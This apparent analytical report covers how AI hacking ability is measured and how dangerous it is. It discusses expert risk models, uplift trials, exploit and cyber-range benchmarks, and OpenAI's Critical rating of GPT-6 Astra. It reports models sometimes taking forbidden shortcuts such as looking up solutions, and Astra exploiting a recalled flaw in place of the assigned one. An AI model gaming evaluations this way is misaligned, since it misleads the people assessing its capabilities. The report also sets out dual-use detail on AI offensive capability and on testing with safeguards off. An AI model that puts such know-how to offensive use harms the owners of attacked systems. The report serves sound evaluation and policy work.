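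Next, nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached estimated how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve particular test problems. They discussed their answers and then estimated again. This takes so long that the team did it for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller firms. For the other eight, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, make the estimates while playing five different security experts.

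Expected losses were higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without it in seven of the nine scenarios, and they rose most for fraudulent emails sent by amateurs. None of the four quantities was consistently the main cause of the increase, which suggests that AI affects both the number of attacks and their quality. The number of attempts per attacker was never the biggest factor, partly because the simulated experts predicted that more attacks would draw more police attention.

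In the other two scenarios, ransomware against large firms and espionage by a leading state, AI seemed to reduce expected losses. Murray and colleagues suggest that this happened because the simulated experts predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled teams, and because their estimates had narrower ranges than the baseline. Narrower ranges leave out some of the very large losses that pull up an average. The apparent fall may be mostly a side effect of the method, so it is weak evidence that AI doesn't help the best attackers.

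Only one scenario had estimates from both human experts and the experts simulated by a language model. Their probabilities were close, but the simulated experts' figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Overall, the human experts expected much larger increases in risk, sometimes more than ten times larger. If the simulated experts also underestimated risk elsewhere, the other eight results are probably too low.

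The simulated experts' estimates were very uncertain. For ransomware against smaller firms with the AI of late 2025, 90% of their simulated results fell between about $9 million and $1.7 billion a year. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, but they hope that publishing them will show other experts where they disagree.

Several of the model's simplifications push the results in different directions. It assumes that defenders don't respond and that attackers can get past any safeguards on the AI, and both assumptions make losses look larger. Other losses may look smaller than they should, because the experts had to allow for rare catastrophes in their heads while estimating averages, which people do badly. The model also multiplies its four quantities together without accounting for how they affect one another. If attacks succeed more often, they pay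 better and more criminals take them up, while victims who lose more money spend more on defence.

The models also work poorly for new pathways. When choosing scenarios, the team removed those that seemed unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. But the Critical threshold is meant to catch cases like this, in which a group gains an ability it never had. The paper discusses a similar case, unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium plant. Nobody does this now, so the baseline is zero, and researchers would have to guess the number of attackers rather than adjust an existing figure. Murray and colleagues say analysts would need a different approach for entirely new types of attack.

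An earlier SaferAI pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), defends using expert judgement when past events can't guide estimates, noting that American nuclear regulators also rely on it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities in which new evidence about one part changes the estimates for the others. SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks. This structure lets researchers replace a guess about a single stage with a measurement when they get one.

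### What happens when people get AI help

Controlled studies of people are one way to measure how much AI helps an attacker. Researchers give some participants an AI model and others only ordinary tools, then compare how far they get with the same task. Tests of models working alone cannot measure how much they help a person, because a person may ignore good advice or follow bad advice.

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes an early study of this kind by Meta. Participants attempted one simulated attack with the internet alone, and then a different one with a language model. Novices completed 22% more phases with the model (39, up from 32), while experts completed 6% fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant. Everyone used the model second, so practice or tiredness could also have affected the results.

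In the largest trial, the research organisation RAND randomly gave half of 157 participants access to AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. RAND ran the trial for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. Participants faced three chains of tasks, each representing a whole attack. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report the trial in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*.

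Almost nobody finished the two harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with a technical background. The differences in whole-chain completion were generally not statistically significant. Novices gained most on the first questions. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the AI gave novices some basic skills or enough motivation to keep going.

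A non-significant result doesn't rule out an effect from the AI. If the two skill groups were equal in size, each comparison had only about 40 people on each side. With around half of them succeeding, a gap would need to be roughly 22 percentage points to be statistically significant. The trial could therefore easily miss a real increase of 18 points, which would matter a great deal across thousands of would-be attackers.

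Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but these results were not significant either. They are also hard to interpret because they exclude everyone who failed. AI may have helped some slow participants finish who would otherwise have given up, in which case the real speedup is larger than the measured one.

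Safeguards also affected the results. Half of the participants with AI were refused at least once, and 40% of those had to ask again three or more times. The trial therefore measured AI with its safeguards on, while SaferAI assumes in its models that attackers have got past them.

The trial's results were out of date within months. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that runs commands itself, using models available in April 2026. It solved every challenge in under an hour, while participants in the trial had been given eight hours. This cost less than $20 in total, and writing the instructions took no real knowledge of hacking.

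For the two harder chains, a novice's chance of success rose from near zero to near certainty. This is the zero case from the stage model, and it happened because the agent did the work that people had failed to do with advice. But the challenges had no defenders who might notice an intruder and respond, and Sperisen and colleagues say future tests need them.

A smaller study found a clearer effect among beginners. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues studied 38 novices who made 101 attempts at eight tasks, some with AI-written code and others with only the internet. With the code, they got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71) and did better on seven of the eight tasks. A second analysis, which compared the size of the effect across tasks, also estimated a benefit, but the result was not statistically significant. In the stage model, getting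 a step further does not make a complete attack more likely if a later stage still has a zero chance of success.

### Who gains the most?

Studies by Aguirre and colleagues and by Che and colleagues both found signs that AI helps weaker participants more. In the study of AI-written code, people below the 60th percentile closed almost half of the gap to the top performers. There is some evidence of the same effect in defence. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) reports that participants with little experience of the kind of data involved became significantly better at detecting intrusions when they worked with a language model.

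The opposite happened in a hacking contest, where experienced teams were considerably more productive with AI and less skilled teams did worse. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that 120 of the 1,078 teams in the three-day competition used AI agents. This was not a randomised trial, so the teams with agents may have differed from the rest in other ways, and the figures come from the organiser, Hack The Box, which sells security training.

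Both patterns could be real. Advice helps most when a person lacks basic knowledge, while an agent that makes mistakes helps most when the person directing it has enough experience to spot them. If so, the experts' advantage should shrink as agents become more reliable. The RAND retest suggests this was already happening by April 2026, at least on targets that no one is actively defending.

None of these studies measured how much AI helps professionals attack a hardened target with active defenders. The experts in Meta's study used a model from 2024, the RAND trial deliberately recruited less skilled people, and the contest had no random assignment. Murray and colleagues say that nobody can run a realistic study of top state teams attacking espionage targets.

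Researchers could come closer than they have to measuring AI's effect on real attacks. They could randomly assign professional security testers to work with or without AI on a realistic network while another team defends it. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people who run uplift trials, recommends shared libraries of tasks so that researchers can repeat a trial when a new model comes out. Without trials involving professionals, a developer has no direct measurement of how much its model would help the people who can already do the most damage.

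## What can tests of hacking ability show?

Most tests of hacking ability involve no human attacker. Testers give a model a computer, some software tools and a target, then measure how far it gets by itself. They can repeat such a test for every new model, and OpenAI's cyber definitions are largely about what a model can do without help. There are four main kinds of these tests.

| Kind of test | What the model starts with | What counts as success | What is missing |
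|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag puzzle | A small system with a planted flaw | Retrieving a hidden piece of text, the "flag" | Real software, defenders, most stages of an attack |
| Exploit from a known flaw | Real software and details of the flaw | Making the software run the attacker's code | Finding the flaw, using the exploit on a victim |
| Search for unknown flaws | Real software and a goal | Reaching the goal, often through a new flaw | The rest of the operation, defenders who respond |
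| Simulated network | A foothold in a network built with weaknesses | Completing a chain of steps, up to control of the network | Getting the foothold, defenders who respond |

### Puzzles

Capture-the-flag puzzles began in contests for human hackers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has about 95 of them, which test skills such as breaking into websites and working out what a program does without its source code. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes four levels of difficulty, ranging from tasks suited to a technical person with little security experience to tasks suited to specialists with at least ten years of it.

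OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that GPT-5 solved 27% of the company's hacking puzzles in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76% that November. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired its puzzle test because recent models scored too close to the maximum for the results to distinguish them, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

No model could complete AISI's expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In a later AISI comparison, covered in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%. Mythos Preview's score differs by more than four points between the two reports, so a gap of a few points between models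 probably means little.

Puzzles give only indirect evidence of whether a model meets OpenAI's definitions. They test skills that a model needs to meet the exploit clause of the High level, so a low score used to be decent evidence that a model was below that level. A high score is much weaker evidence that a model has reached it, because the programs in the puzzles are small and somebody designed each puzzle to have a solution.

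### Exploits from known flaws

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests models on 41 published flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Each model gets the source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, but no example of an attack. Lee and Brumley argue that earlier tests counted a crash as success, although crashing a program is much easier than controlling it. They therefore score 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own code. Models get three attempts per flaw, each with up to 300 rounds of thinking and tool use.

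In May 2026, each of the nine models tested reached the faulty code on at least 38 of the 41 flaws. Under the standard set-up, only Mythos Preview reached the final milestone, on 18 flaws. GPT-5.5 reached it once, using OpenAI's own coding tool. By July, the most capable US models reached it on an average of 20 flaws, according to a joint assessment with AISI published by CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models.

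*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test built from 898 flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). The model gets an input that triggers the flaw but, by default, not the patch. It succeeds if it retrieves a protected flag and a second AI agent confirms that the model used the assigned flaw. With a two-hour limit and standard protections switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws, GPT-5.5 on 120, GPT-5.4 on 54, and no other model on more than 15.

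GPT-5.5 looks close to Mythos Preview on ExploitGym but far behind it on ExploitBench. Much of this difference is probably due to the protections, which ExploitBench leaves on. When Wang and colleagues re-ran the successful ExploitGym tasks with protections on, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. On V8 alone, Mythos Preview still succeeded on 17 flaws and GPT-5.5 on 3, a gap much closer to the one on ExploitBench.

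These tests cover half of the exploit clause at the High level, which requires a model to find vulnerabilities as well as exploit them. They cover less of the Critical clause, because all 41 flaws are in V8, which is a hardened target but only one system, and none of them is a zero-day. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) extends this kind of test to Windows as well as Linux, but it scores five intermediate milestones and stops short of a full exploit.

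### Searches for unknown flaws

A more realistic test gives the model current software and leaves it to find a way in. FrontierCyber, run by the AI security company Irregular, has 226 challenges on ordinary commercial software and hardware. Irregular doesn't add flaws to these products or tell the model how to attack them. A model can succeed by finding a new flaw or, in some challenges, by exploiting a known one in a realistic configuration.

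GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that preceded Astra, solved 34 of the 226, or 15%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* breaks down the results by predicted difficulty: Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones, 17% of the hard ones and none of the few "elite" ones. The predictions barely matched Sol's results, so a label such as "hard" is a poor guide to what a model can do. Sol did worse on Sandbox Bench, an internal OpenAI test, where it solved one of 22 challenges, 21 of which involve zero-days.

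SEC-bench Pro, a public test, also requires models to find flaws, in this case 183 in two browser engines. The test's makers already know about these flaws, and the grader has to determine whether a model has found the intended one. OpenAI discovered that the public grader often could not trace a crash to its cause, which limited how high models could score, so it added an AI agent to check the results.

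OpenAI also runs a few long tests led by its own experts. The model gets a widely used, hardened target, such as a browser, along with its source code and standard research tools. It has to find and exploit new flaws in the target. The experts may supervise for safety and check the results, but may not suggest ideas or steer the research. These tests most closely match the exploit clause of the Critical definition. Their results are also the hardest for outsiders to assess, because there are very few targets and OpenAI does not name them while the flaws may be unpatched.

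A lasting public test built on zero-day flaws may be impossible. Publishing the answer to a challenge exposes the flaw, and once the owner fixes it, the challenge becomes a test of known flaws.

### Simulated networks

AISI's main simulated network, or cyber range, is The Last Ones. It has about 20 machines, and taking over the whole network involves 32 steps that require a model to combine many different skills. The table shows average progress at different limits on tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. The first two rows come from *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on its ranges, and the others come from AISI's later tests.

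| Model and date | Token limit | Average steps, of 32 | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 100 million | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Leading US models, July 2026 | 100 million | 28.5 | Up to 7 of 10 |

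A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The best models of February 2026 completed fewer than two steps on average. In May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the whole range in 3 of 10 attempts.

Irregular's CyScenarioBench has ten scenarios in which a model must plan an operation, adapt, and recover from its own failures. GPT-5.6 Sol solved six at least once, with an average success rate of 27%. The number of scenarios solved matters more for an attacker who can easily retry, and the average success rate matters more for one who gets a single chance.

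Cyber ranges are relevant to the High level's clause on automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. AISI drew a narrower conclusion about Mythos Preview, that it could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company systems once somebody had given it access to the network.

### Clauses that no public test covers well

No public test shows whether a model can build zero-day exploits for "many" hardened critical systems. FrontierCyber covers a wide range of products, but its tasks are private, and products such as databases and phones are not necessarily critical systems. Cooling Tower is closer to critical infrastructure, but it is one small simulation.

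The operations clause of the Critical definition is even harder to test, because it requires "novel" strategies. Designers build each range with an intended path, so a model that completes one may only have rediscovered their plan. Testers would need a target with no prepared path and experts who could judge whether the model's plan was new. OpenAI does not define "novel," so the experts might well disagree.

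Stealth is another gap in these tests. In December 2025 OpenAI described a High model as one that could build zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or meaningfully assist with "complex, stealthy" intrusions. AISI's ranges don't penalize models for setting off alarms. Irregular tests evasion in its Atomic Challenges, which are short, narrow tasks. Sol averaged 51% on the evasion tasks, compared with 85% on finding and exploiting flaws and 94% on simulated network attacks.

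### How fast has the ability grown?

AISI combines its puzzle results into a "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. Task length is the time a human expert would need. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The horizon would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

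The suite also no longer had enough difficult tasks to measure the best models. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. In July AISI estimated a horizon of about 14 hours for the best models when they had a generous token limit. That figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours.

The human times are also uncertain. AISI timed people on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. Its estimate for The Last Ones rose from 14 hours in the original paper to 20 in later posts. I trust the direction of the trend much more than any particular doubling time.

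### Models may remember the answer

Many tests use published flaws that a model may have read about during training. In one ExploitBench task, GPT-6 Astra failed to build an exploit from the flaw OpenAI had assigned. It then recalled a different published flaw in V8 and used it to run its own code. OpenAI thinks exposure to old flaws may have inflated Astra's ExploitBench scores, which the next section covers.

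ExploitGym's judge would have rejected that run, and it rejects many others. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but used the assigned flaw for only 120 of them, while Mythos Preview captured 226 and used it for 157. Recall may explain some of these cases, but Wang and colleagues found that the models had often discovered a more useful flaw near the assigned one. That is arguably more impressive than completing the task, but the flag is the same either way, so testers have to read the transcript to find out how the model captured it.

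Lee and Brumley made copying harder by changing the relevant values each time they graded a submission. As a result, 429 submissions that relied on fixed values failed. Models could still recall general techniques, and Lee and Brumley observed this, though human experts rely on remembered techniques too.

Newer flaws are a better check on whether models are relying on recall. OpenAI built a version of ExploitBench from flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI also uses SRE-Bench, which tests whether models can understand compiled programs that outsiders have never seen. Sol solved 68.7% of its challenges within four attempts. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.4 exploited a V8 flaw first reported after the model's training data ended. These results mean recall can't account for all of the progress.

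If a model solves a test by remembering the answer, its score is weaker evidence that it can find and exploit zero-days. But an attacker who wants to exploit known flaws on unpatched computers, as in the WannaCry attack, gains just as much from a model that remembers the answer as from one that works it out.

### Nobody is defending the target

The best evidence on how the absence of defenders affects test results comes from *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), which tested AI attackers against AI defenders. Without a defender, the attackers achieved 41% to 100% success, depending on the cyber range. With Claude Opus 4.6 defending, they took control of none of the 15 machines in a simulated military network. In a simulated company, they still got in, but took three times as long and gained control of 45% fewer machines.

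Attacks by current models also tend to be noticed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wrote in March 2026 that they were noisy and fairly easy to detect, as *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tested models on a set of realistic cyber ranges, found that they could alter their attacks to get past a machine's defences but still left warning signs. Their results also varied a lot from one run to the next.

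This is a serious objection to using range scores to predict attacks on banks or power companies. It is weaker for small firms, which may have nobody watching their networks at night. Skills that models show on the ranges also transfer to at least some real systems. In July 2026 AISI described how a model had examined AISI's research platform and found a way for an ordinary user to reach other people's work and data. The path had five steps, and finding it cost less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

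### The model gets a head start

Exploit tests usually tell the model where the flaw is, and ranges let it start inside the network. Such help makes the lower milestones in ExploitBench easier to reach. Nearly every model reaches the faulty code because the patch points to it, and some patches include a test that triggers the flaw. Lee and Brumley therefore treat reaching the code as a minimum and put more weight on the later milestones.

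Irregular's results for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that the head start matters at later stages too. Sol averaged 85% on narrowly defined tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, but solved only 15% of the FrontierCyber challenges, which came with no guidance on where to look. The FrontierCyber targets are also harder, so the missing guidance explains only part of the gap.

A test that starts the model with a patch or a foothold can still be realistic, because some attackers start with the same advantage. Attackers can read patches as soon as companies publish them, and the criminals who attacked Change Healthcare began with stolen login details.

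### Refusals and small budgets hide ability

Safeguards can reduce a score to zero without changing the model's underlying ability. Wang and colleagues ran their main tests with the companies' filters off. When they switched OpenAI's standard filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit in any task, and in 88% of cases the filters stopped it before it used any tools. A model can also refuse because of its training, as GPT-5.4 did on 36 tasks with the filters off. A developer deciding whether to rate a model High needs the result without filters, while somebody estimating the risk from the released product needs both results.

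Models can also score lower on these tests because they give up. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 ExploitGym tasks, fewer than half as many as the older Opus 4.6, partly because it often stopped early after concluding that a flaw was impossible to exploit. The lower score could reflect worse hacking ability or only less persistence, which an attacker might be able to fix with better instructions.

The token budget has a larger effect. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of tasks only after AISI raised the token limit from 10 million to 50 million. Such a run cost about $10 on average, which most criminals could afford. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' estimated time horizon from about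 2 hours to about 14 hours and made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper.

A low score often means that testers stopped too soon. It can also come from testing a model only once, since the later version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed Cooling Tower when the first version could not. But letting a model run longer doesn't always help. On ExploitBench, the weaker models mostly got stuck before using up their 300 rounds, which led Lee and Brumley to think that the models' reasoning was the limit.

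These effects make scores too low, but cheating can make them too high. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested sometimes tried forbidden shortcuts, such as looking up solutions online. AISI reads transcripts by hand to keep this cheating out of its results.

### Why a score is not a probability of severe harm

Suppose a model completes The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. Even on that one cyber range, this result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. AISI also built The Last Ones so that an attack was possible, rather than choosing a real network at random.

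A success rate is also only one of the quantities in an estimate of harm like SaferAI's. Even at a 6% success rate against defended companies, an attacker who tries 50 would expect to get into three. No test of a model measures how many people attack or how often they try.

Nor do these tests include victims who switch to manual work or rebuild their computers, although recovery has helped to limit past losses.

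The scores also count every task equally, although some exploits could do far more harm than others. Forty exploits for flaws that everyone has patched may be harmless, while one for an unknown flaw in the current version of a popular browser could endanger a billion people. Lee and Brumley warn against reading their scores as a rate of successful attacks. Their test leaves out the work of turning a demonstration into a usable weapon and making it reliable on computers that differ from the test machine.

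OpenAI's cyber thresholds require evidence of what a model can do, not an estimate of how likely it is to cause harm. One documented success can show that a model can build a zero-day exploit for a hardened system. Showing that it can do so for "many" systems takes more successes. Failures can't prove that a model lacks the ability, however many there are.

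## Why did OpenAI place GPT-6 Astra above its Critical threshold?

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical mainly because the model found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system, then built working exploits for them without expert guidance. This is strong evidence that Astra can break into well-protected software, but weaker evidence that it can break into "many" critical systems, as the definition requires. OpenAI has published very little on whether Astra can invent new attack strategies.

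### From "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI first said on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, which was still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release.

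Eleven days later, OpenAI still said only that Astra "may meet" the threshold. It also disclosed that it had stopped some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning. On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI announced that it believed Astra met the threshold. In the same post, it judged the model's safeguards good enough for release, and it released Astra two days later.

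The change in wording matters because OpenAI sometimes assigns a level as a precaution. When it added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to Astra's system card on 22 September, it wrote that it was "treating" them as High. By then it was making the stronger claim that Astra "meets" the Critical threshold.

### What Astra did in the tests

Astra's most eye-catching result was 100% on ExploitBench, which it scored even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. This is probably also its least informative result, because the model may have remembered some of the published flaws. To avoid this problem, OpenAI built a newer version of the benchmark, which covers 20 serious flaws. On it, Astra ran its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found two zero-days and used them in its exploits, although the task was only to exploit known flaws.

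The most important evidence comes from long tests that OpenAI's experts supervised without offering ideas. For these tests, OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 subagents, helper agents that can work on parts of a problem at the same time.

In the browser test, Astra took 29 hours to find several previously unknown flaws and build an exploit chain that escaped the browser's protective isolation and ran commands on the underlying computer. The experts then found that the test version lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its exploit to that release. It succeeded after another 12 hours.

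In the operating system test, Astra again found several unknown flaws. Within 12 hours it had an exploit that gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine. OpenAI's two descriptions of the test differ on whether the model used several flaws or only one. The exploit works only for someone who already has access to the machine, so by itself it is less dangerous than the browser exploit.

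OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers and withheld the products' names because many computers may still be unpatched. Withholding the names is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from judging how difficult the targets were.

The security company Irregular tested Astra separately. The table combines its results, as OpenAI published them, with two of OpenAI's automated tests.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
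|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber: challenges solved, of 226 on real products | 34 | 86 |
| CyScenarioBench: scenarios solved at least once, of 10 | 6 | 9 |
| CyScenarioBench: average success rate | 27% | 59% |

| Sandbox Bench: challenges solved, of 22 | 1 | 10 |
| SRE-Bench: compiled programs fully understood within four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |

Astra's successes on FrontierCyber included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One would let someone without a login read and change any data in a widely used cloud database system. Irregular estimated that each success cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol.

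But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category, Elite. This suggests that Astra rarely succeeds at this level, but seven challenges are too few to show that it never would. A model that solves a third of such challenges would still fail all seven about 6% of the time.

On Irregular's short tasks, Astra averaged 100% at finding and exploiting flaws but only 52% at avoiding detection. If an organisation watches its network closely, an attacker might therefore gain less from Astra than one would expect from its other scores.

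### How many systems, and how critical?

The first of the two clauses in the Critical definition requires a model to build working zero-day exploits in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention. Astra clearly built working zero-day exploits for real software, and it came close to doing so without human intervention. A person had to notice that the first browser exploit worked only against a weaker version, and then tell Astra to continue. But that person didn't help with the exploit itself, and a criminal could give the same instruction.

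It is less clear whether the targets were hardened. OpenAI describes both the browser and the operating system as hardened, but in Irregular's tests Astra failed against every target the firm considered fully hardened. Irregular may use a stricter standard, or it may have added extra defences to its hardest targets. Astra did break into the current official release of a major browser, which is hardened by ordinary standards.

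"Many" is the hardest word to check. OpenAI's experts supervised "several" long tests, and the system card describes two successes without giving the number of failures. Irregular's 86 successes might not count as many, because a model can pass some FrontierCyber challenges with a known flaw, and several challenges might involve the same product.

Sandbox Bench adds ten successes, at least nine of them with zero-days, because only one of its challenges involves a known flaw. Astra broke four of five runtimes (programs that run other code), five of fourteen programs that read files, and one of three gateways that control outgoing traffic. But these are individual components, chosen to resemble software in OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI says its security does not depend on such components because other layers of defence surround them.

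The published results involve browsers, phones and databases, which are critical only because so much depends on them. None involves a power station, a payment network or a military system. Astra's skill at finding flaws would probably carry over to industrial software, some of which is older and easier to break. An attacker would still have to learn how the equipment works, which took months in the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid.

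OpenAI also does not describe a score at which a model becomes Critical in cybersecurity. For biology, it set provisional cut-offs, such as 0.60 on a test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, where Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI allows itself to decide based on all the evidence, so it did not need a cut-off to justify the label. But without a cut-off, nobody outside the company can tell how far Astra exceeded the threshold.

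Astra meets the exploit clause on a reasonable reading. To establish that it also meets a strict reading, OpenAI would have to publish a count of distinct hardened systems and show that they were critical in more than a loose sense.

### Astra's attack strategies

A model can also be Critical if it invents and carries out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a goal. OpenAI does not say which clause Astra met, but it paraphrases only the exploits clause in its plain-language explanation of the decision.

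The closest published evidence that Astra can plan new kinds of attack is its impressive result on CyScenarioBench, where it solved nine of ten scenarios. But people designed those scenarios, and neither OpenAI nor Irregular reports that Astra's plans were unlike known ones.

The long expert-led tests show Astra completing one difficult stage of an attack, but the strategy clause requires a whole attack. The tests ended when the exploit worked, so Astra never had to steal data, disrupt a service or hide from a defender. OpenAI does give new zero-days as an example of what makes an operation novel, so on a loose reading any attack using Astra's exploits might meet the clause. The strategy clause would then add little to the exploit clause.

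OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in August, when he told reporters that Astra's result was evidence that powerful new models will "do quite unprecedented things in the real world" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). This is a prediction, and he did not describe an unprecedented way of causing harm.

### Three catastrophes with precedents

OpenAI designed Astra's safeguards against misuse around three catastrophic scenarios. All three have precedents in kind.

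- An exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system. WannaCry and NotPetya both spread this way in 2017.
- Disruption of industrial equipment or other critical infrastructure. Attackers cut power in Ukraine in 2015, and Stuxnet damaged centrifuges in Iran.
- A major break-in to international financial systems, with losses in the billions. In 2016, thieves broke into Bangladesh's central bank and sent false payment orders for nearly $1 billion over SWIFT, the network that banks use to instruct one another. They got away with $81 million.

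The precedents were smaller than the catastrophes OpenAI has in mind, so they don't make the scenarios less serious. But OpenAI reserves its Critical level for new kinds of threat, and a larger version of an old attack is an amplified harm. The financial scenario may not be severe under OpenAI's definition, which refers to "hundreds of billions" of dollars, implying at least $200 billion. A "multibillion-dollar" loss could be $5 billion, a fortieth of that amount. Perhaps OpenAI set a lower threshold for safeguards so that it would stop smaller attacks before they grew.

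OpenAI's method of assessment is also better suited to measuring the amplification of known harms than to identifying new ones. For each scenario, OpenAI asks whether Astra reduces the "expertise, time, cost, or operational effort" an attack takes. An analyst would use the same quantities to measure how much a model helps with an existing kind of attack. A large reduction would be enough for the High level.

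The threat model deals separately with attacks that Astra might start without anyone asking. Such attacks have far fewer precedents. But whether a model attacks unprompted depends on its behaviour as well as its skill, and the Critical definition covers only skill.

Astra is easier to classify as Critical under OpenAI's cyber definition than under the general principle behind it. The cyber definition depends on how well a model can attack hardened systems by itself. The general principle requires a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI has not named one that Astra's hacking ability would create.

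### The best case for the label

The best defence of the Critical label is that people who previously lacked the ability could now cause the kind of damage seen in past cyber disasters. WannaCry and NotPetya relied on a leaked NSA exploit for a flaw that already had a patch. Stuxnet used zero-days, but two governments probably built it for a particular target.

Astra built a zero-day exploit chain for the official release of a major browser in 41 hours, without technical ideas from anyone else. Until recently, a group without specialists could not readily get one except by buying it, which could cost millions of dollars. If such a group used one to spread an attack, even victims who had installed every update would have no patch on the first day. Worms and states with zero-days are known threats, but the world has little experience of small groups that can produce zero-days whenever they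 want.

OpenAI's rules give this argument some support. Under its "net new" criterion, OpenAI counts a new actor or a lower cost as novelty, although the criterion does not define the Critical level.

The case for the Critical rating is stronger because an attacker can run the model repeatedly. Suppose an attacker can afford 50 runs like the browser test, and only one in ten succeeds. The attacker would still expect five exploit chains. Because many runs could happen at once, defenders would have to repair several serious flaws at the same time, whereas a team of human specialists would have produced the exploits one by one. OpenAI has not published what a run costs or how often one fails, so the real numbers could be much better or much worse for the attacker.

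There is also a case for erring on the side of caution. OpenAI's framework treats a test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use models after release. Wrongly rating a model Critical would delay the company by some weeks and annoy some customers, while wrongly rating it High could lead the company to release a dangerous ability with safeguards that are too weak.

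It is also reasonable to be somewhat sceptical of the company's motives. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, notes that OpenAI sees sales of cyber defence as a critical revenue stream. Labelling a model as the company's most capable at hacking also advertises it to defenders. But delaying the model and restricting its use, as OpenAI did, would be an expensive way to get publicity, and the test results would justify concern whatever the motive.

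This defence supports the label as a warning about new actors, but it doesn't establish that Astra enables a new kind of harm. Much of it would also have applied to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April. Astra was the first model to reach OpenAI's Critical level, but it was not necessarily the first with such abilities.

### Did OpenAI stop when its rules told it to?

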